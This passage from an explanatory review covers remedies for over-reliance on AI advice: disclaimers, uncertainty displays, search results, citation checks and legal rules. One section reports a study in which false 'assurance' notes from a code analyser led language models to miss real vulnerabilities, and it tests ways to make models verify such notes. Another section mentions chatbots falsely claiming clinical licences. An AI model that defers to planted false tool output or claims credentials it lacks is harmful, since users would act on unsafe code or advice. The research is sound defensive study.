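Only the disclaimer improved both figures, but the improvement was modest and the evidence for it is fragile. With the disclaimer, the ratio of good to bad reliance was significantly better than with plain advice (p = 0.04), but this was one of many comparisons, and no remedy improved the ratio on the estimation task. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

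Highlighting made people more cautious about all advice. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 60 cases, with the AI right in 40 and the person right in 20. If highlighting raises resistance to wrong advice by 18 points and lowers adoption of right advice by 14, as the table suggests, the person keeps 3.6 more right answers but misses 5.6 more corrections. If the AI is instead right in 20 cases and the person in 40, the person keeps 7.2 more right answers and misses 2.8 more corrections. A remedy that works in a laboratory where half the advice is wrong could therefore do harm with a more accurate system.

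People also took longer to use advice with highlighting or an implied answer. On the estimation task, implying the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Bo and colleagues found no sign that this extra time led to better use of the advice.

More detailed displays of uncertainty have had unexpected effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 US graduates eight difficult medical questions, four of them with a wrong answer from a language model. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open the model's links or search the web.

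Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the model was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right. Marking a few words as doubtful may have made the rest look certain. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. With the scores, people opened links on 32% of questions rather than 56%, and searched the web on 25% rather than 34%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking sources.

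None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident, so the scores may have given even careful readers little useful information. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so level of detail may not explain all the differences in their results.

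Stating doubt in plain words may work better than giving scores. In an experiment on medical questions, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who saw a model express uncertainty relied less on its wrong answers and gave more right ones, particularly when the model used the first person. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

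*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested stated uncertainty together with citations in a pilot with six people, who decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Half the answers began with a statement of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Half had a citation that supported the answer, and half had a working link to an unrelated page. People opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with a statement of doubt and 30% of the others.

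When doubt was stated, adoption fell from 60.0% to 50.0% with mismatched citations and from 63.3% to 56.7% with matched ones. Each percentage comes from 60 decisions, so adoptions fell by six and four respectively. The researchers conclude that stating doubt reduced adoption when the citation did not match and had little effect when it did, but a difference of two decisions among six people is no evidence of such selectivity.

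Among people who opened the source, adoption was 58% with a matching citation and 16% with a mismatched one, which is what checking should achieve. But combining these rates with the overall totals implies that people who did not open the source accepted about 62% of answers with matching citations and 99% of those with mismatched ones. This difference is puzzling because they should not have been able to tell the two apart without opening the source. Chance, an unequal mix of questions or a reporting error could explain it.

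Even a clear result from the pilot would not have shown whether stating doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. The researchers made half the answers wrong, but they reported adoption according to whether the citation matched, not whether the answer was right, and a right answer can have a mismatched citation.

### Search results beside the answer

Search results give readers something to check an answer against, whereas a warning only suggests checking. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults nine answers from language models. Three were true, three contained a small falsehood (such as the claim that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines), and three contained a large one.

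One group saw only the answers. A second, the "static" group, also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third, the "dynamic" group, had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers typed in. The table shows how accurate people thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Search results | True answers | Small falsehoods | Large falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
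| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Static | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Dynamic | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones, which most warnings and uncertainty displays fail to do. Only people who ran their own search rated true answers significantly higher. The two groups' search results were about equally relevant and correct, so their quality does not explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust evidence from a system that confirms its own answer, though the study did not test this.

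Small falsehoods still scored about 3.4, above the midpoint of the scale. Someone who rated the claim about gum that highly might well repeat it. The study did not measure decisions, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on the false answers.

About 91% of the search results included a correct answer, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which many websites correct. The tenant's question would be harder, because if the property company's claim about section 48 appeared on several sites, a search could make her more confident in it. Searching also takes effort, and people in both search groups rated the language model less favourably (3.3 compared with 3.55 out of 5), so a company that adds search results may inform its users better but make them like its product less.

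### Changing the answer

Some remedies improve the citations instead of relying on readers to check them. The simplest is an automatic check that each source exists. It would have caught the invented cases in the Georgia divorce order, but few of the faults that Onweller and colleagues found, because nearly all of those links worked. Catching the other faults requires a second check that compares each source with the claim it is cited for.

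Suppose that 20% of an answer's citations are unsupported, and that the checking program misjudges 12% of the supported citations and 12% of the unsupported ones. About two-thirds of the citations it flags will be unsupported, compared with about 3% of those it does not flag. A reader who ignored the flagged citations would lose some supported ones but could rely much more on the rest.

Citation accuracy does not guarantee better decisions. Readers may stop checking anything that the program has not flagged, as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. They may also respond to the display itself rather than to what it shows, as when Li and Aral's colour-coding lowered trust even where it marked well-supported statements. To test whether the check improves decisions, researchers would have to show people right and wrong answers, with and without it, and record what they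 decided.

Quoting the relevant passage saves the reader from having to find it. CORA did this for the dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues used a model to highlight the relevant sentences, without giving it CORA's answer, so that the highlighting would not favour that answer. Every physician saw these passages without the names of their sources, so the experiment cannot show whether either quoting the text or hiding the names helped. A trial could test both by randomly assigning some physicians to see only references and others to see passages with their sources named.

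The evidence that removing a label can help is stronger. In *Label Over Logic?*, people were much better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when the comments had no label than when a label named a human author. Hiding the author makes sense for an argument, but with health advice it would remove useful information.

Removing a cue from a model's answer may also be too late if the cue has already influenced the rest of the answer. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove or check the cue before the model used it.

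Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that explanations did not help people judge a model's predictions. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but explanations did not significantly change accuracy.

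An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' earlier experiment with the fictional AI Theta showed a similar pattern.

### Making the model check its sources

Models defer to tools as well as to people. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and made some of the notes false. False assurances claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. Reading the code was enough to show that either kind of note was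 false.

In five of the 11 model configurations, false assurances significantly lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and in two configurations they raised it. The models' written answers suggest that a false alarm led them to look for the check it said was missing, which they then found, while a false assurance gave them a reason to stop looking.

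Some models call almost all code vulnerable, so a false alarm has little room to change their verdicts. To reduce this problem, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

Across seven models not used to develop the measure, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 0.11 on average, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.06. The asymmetry was 0.16 after rounding.

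The failure came mostly from not checking the notes. One model, deepseek-chat, often didn't check false assurances against the code unless asked. When the researchers asked it to check each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Liu and Gao then tested ways to make deepseek-chat check more. The table shows, in percentage points, how each one changed the model's accuracy on vulnerable code with false assurances. They ran the first tests on two different sets of code, so small differences between rows mean little.

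| Change | First test | Test on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 | +7 |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 | Not tested |
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | No effect | Not tested |
| Have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 | Not tested |
| Check the notes in a separate step and remove refuted ones | +6 | Not tested |
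| Check the notes separately and list refuted ones as contradicted | +13 | +12 |

Of four methods tested on 83 pieces of code, presenting assurances as claims to verify performed best, but its gain on new code was not statistically significant. Luck probably inflated the first result, because the researchers chose the method using the same code on which they measured its gain. The same could happen to any company that tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best.

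Printing the cited line beside each note, which resembles quoting a passage for a reader, had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false note. Giving a verdict first, the counterpart of cognitive forcing, did little against false assurances but made true notes somewhat more useful. Similarly, the puzzle-solvers made better use of ChatGPT after answering alone.

The separate check worked best when the model also saw which claims the code contradicted. On new code, it raised accuracy from 54% to 66% with false assurances and made no difference with true notes. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points, and accuracy on vulnerable code with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant. The method doubles the number of requests to the model. Deleting every assurance would take less computation, but it did not help against false assurances and lowered deepseek-chat's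 accuracy by 10 points when the notes were true.

This method suits code unusually well because the evidence is already in the prompt. To check a claim about section 48, a chatbot would first have to retrieve the right version of the statute. The study also involved no human decisions, and neither did attempts to change a model from the inside, such as the steering vector that Mammen and colleagues subtracted to weaken a physician's influence. A more careful model would give people better answers, but might also make them less prepared for the remaining errors.

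### Rules

Laws and court rules mostly require someone to be aware, honest or careful, without specifying how. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

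The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the actual start date depends on the outcome of that proposal. Whatever the date, the article would usually not cover a general chatbot that answers a tenant's question.

Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias helps only in part. Explaining the bias to people made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. The trial of AI-trained physicians cannot settle how much awareness helps. An organisation could meet a duty to inform its staff about automation bias and still have staff who overlook whatever the system fails to report. Testing staff with planted errors would measure more directly whether oversight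 works.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and operators of AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a system has a health care licence or that a licensed person is providing its advice. A chatbot that wrote "as a licensed therapist, I recommend" would be an obvious target. The law applies to both advertising and the system's output, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it.

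Landrum and colleagues' experiment with nurses gives some reason to expect an effect, but the law does not stop a chatbot from writing like a clinician. Researchers could compare how often chatbots claimed credentials before and after January 2026, then test whether removing those claims changes what patients do.

Organisations can also be liable for what their chatbots tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling gives companies a reason to prevent errors, and suggests that they cannot expect customers to check a chatbot's answers against the rest of the website.

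Lawyers had a duty to verify what they file before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for false citations from AI, treating them as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool.

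Lawyers continue to appear in Charlotin's database despite these penalties, but a raw count cannot show whether the duty has any effect. A better test would compare courts that introduced a certification rule with similar courts that did not, checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after the change.
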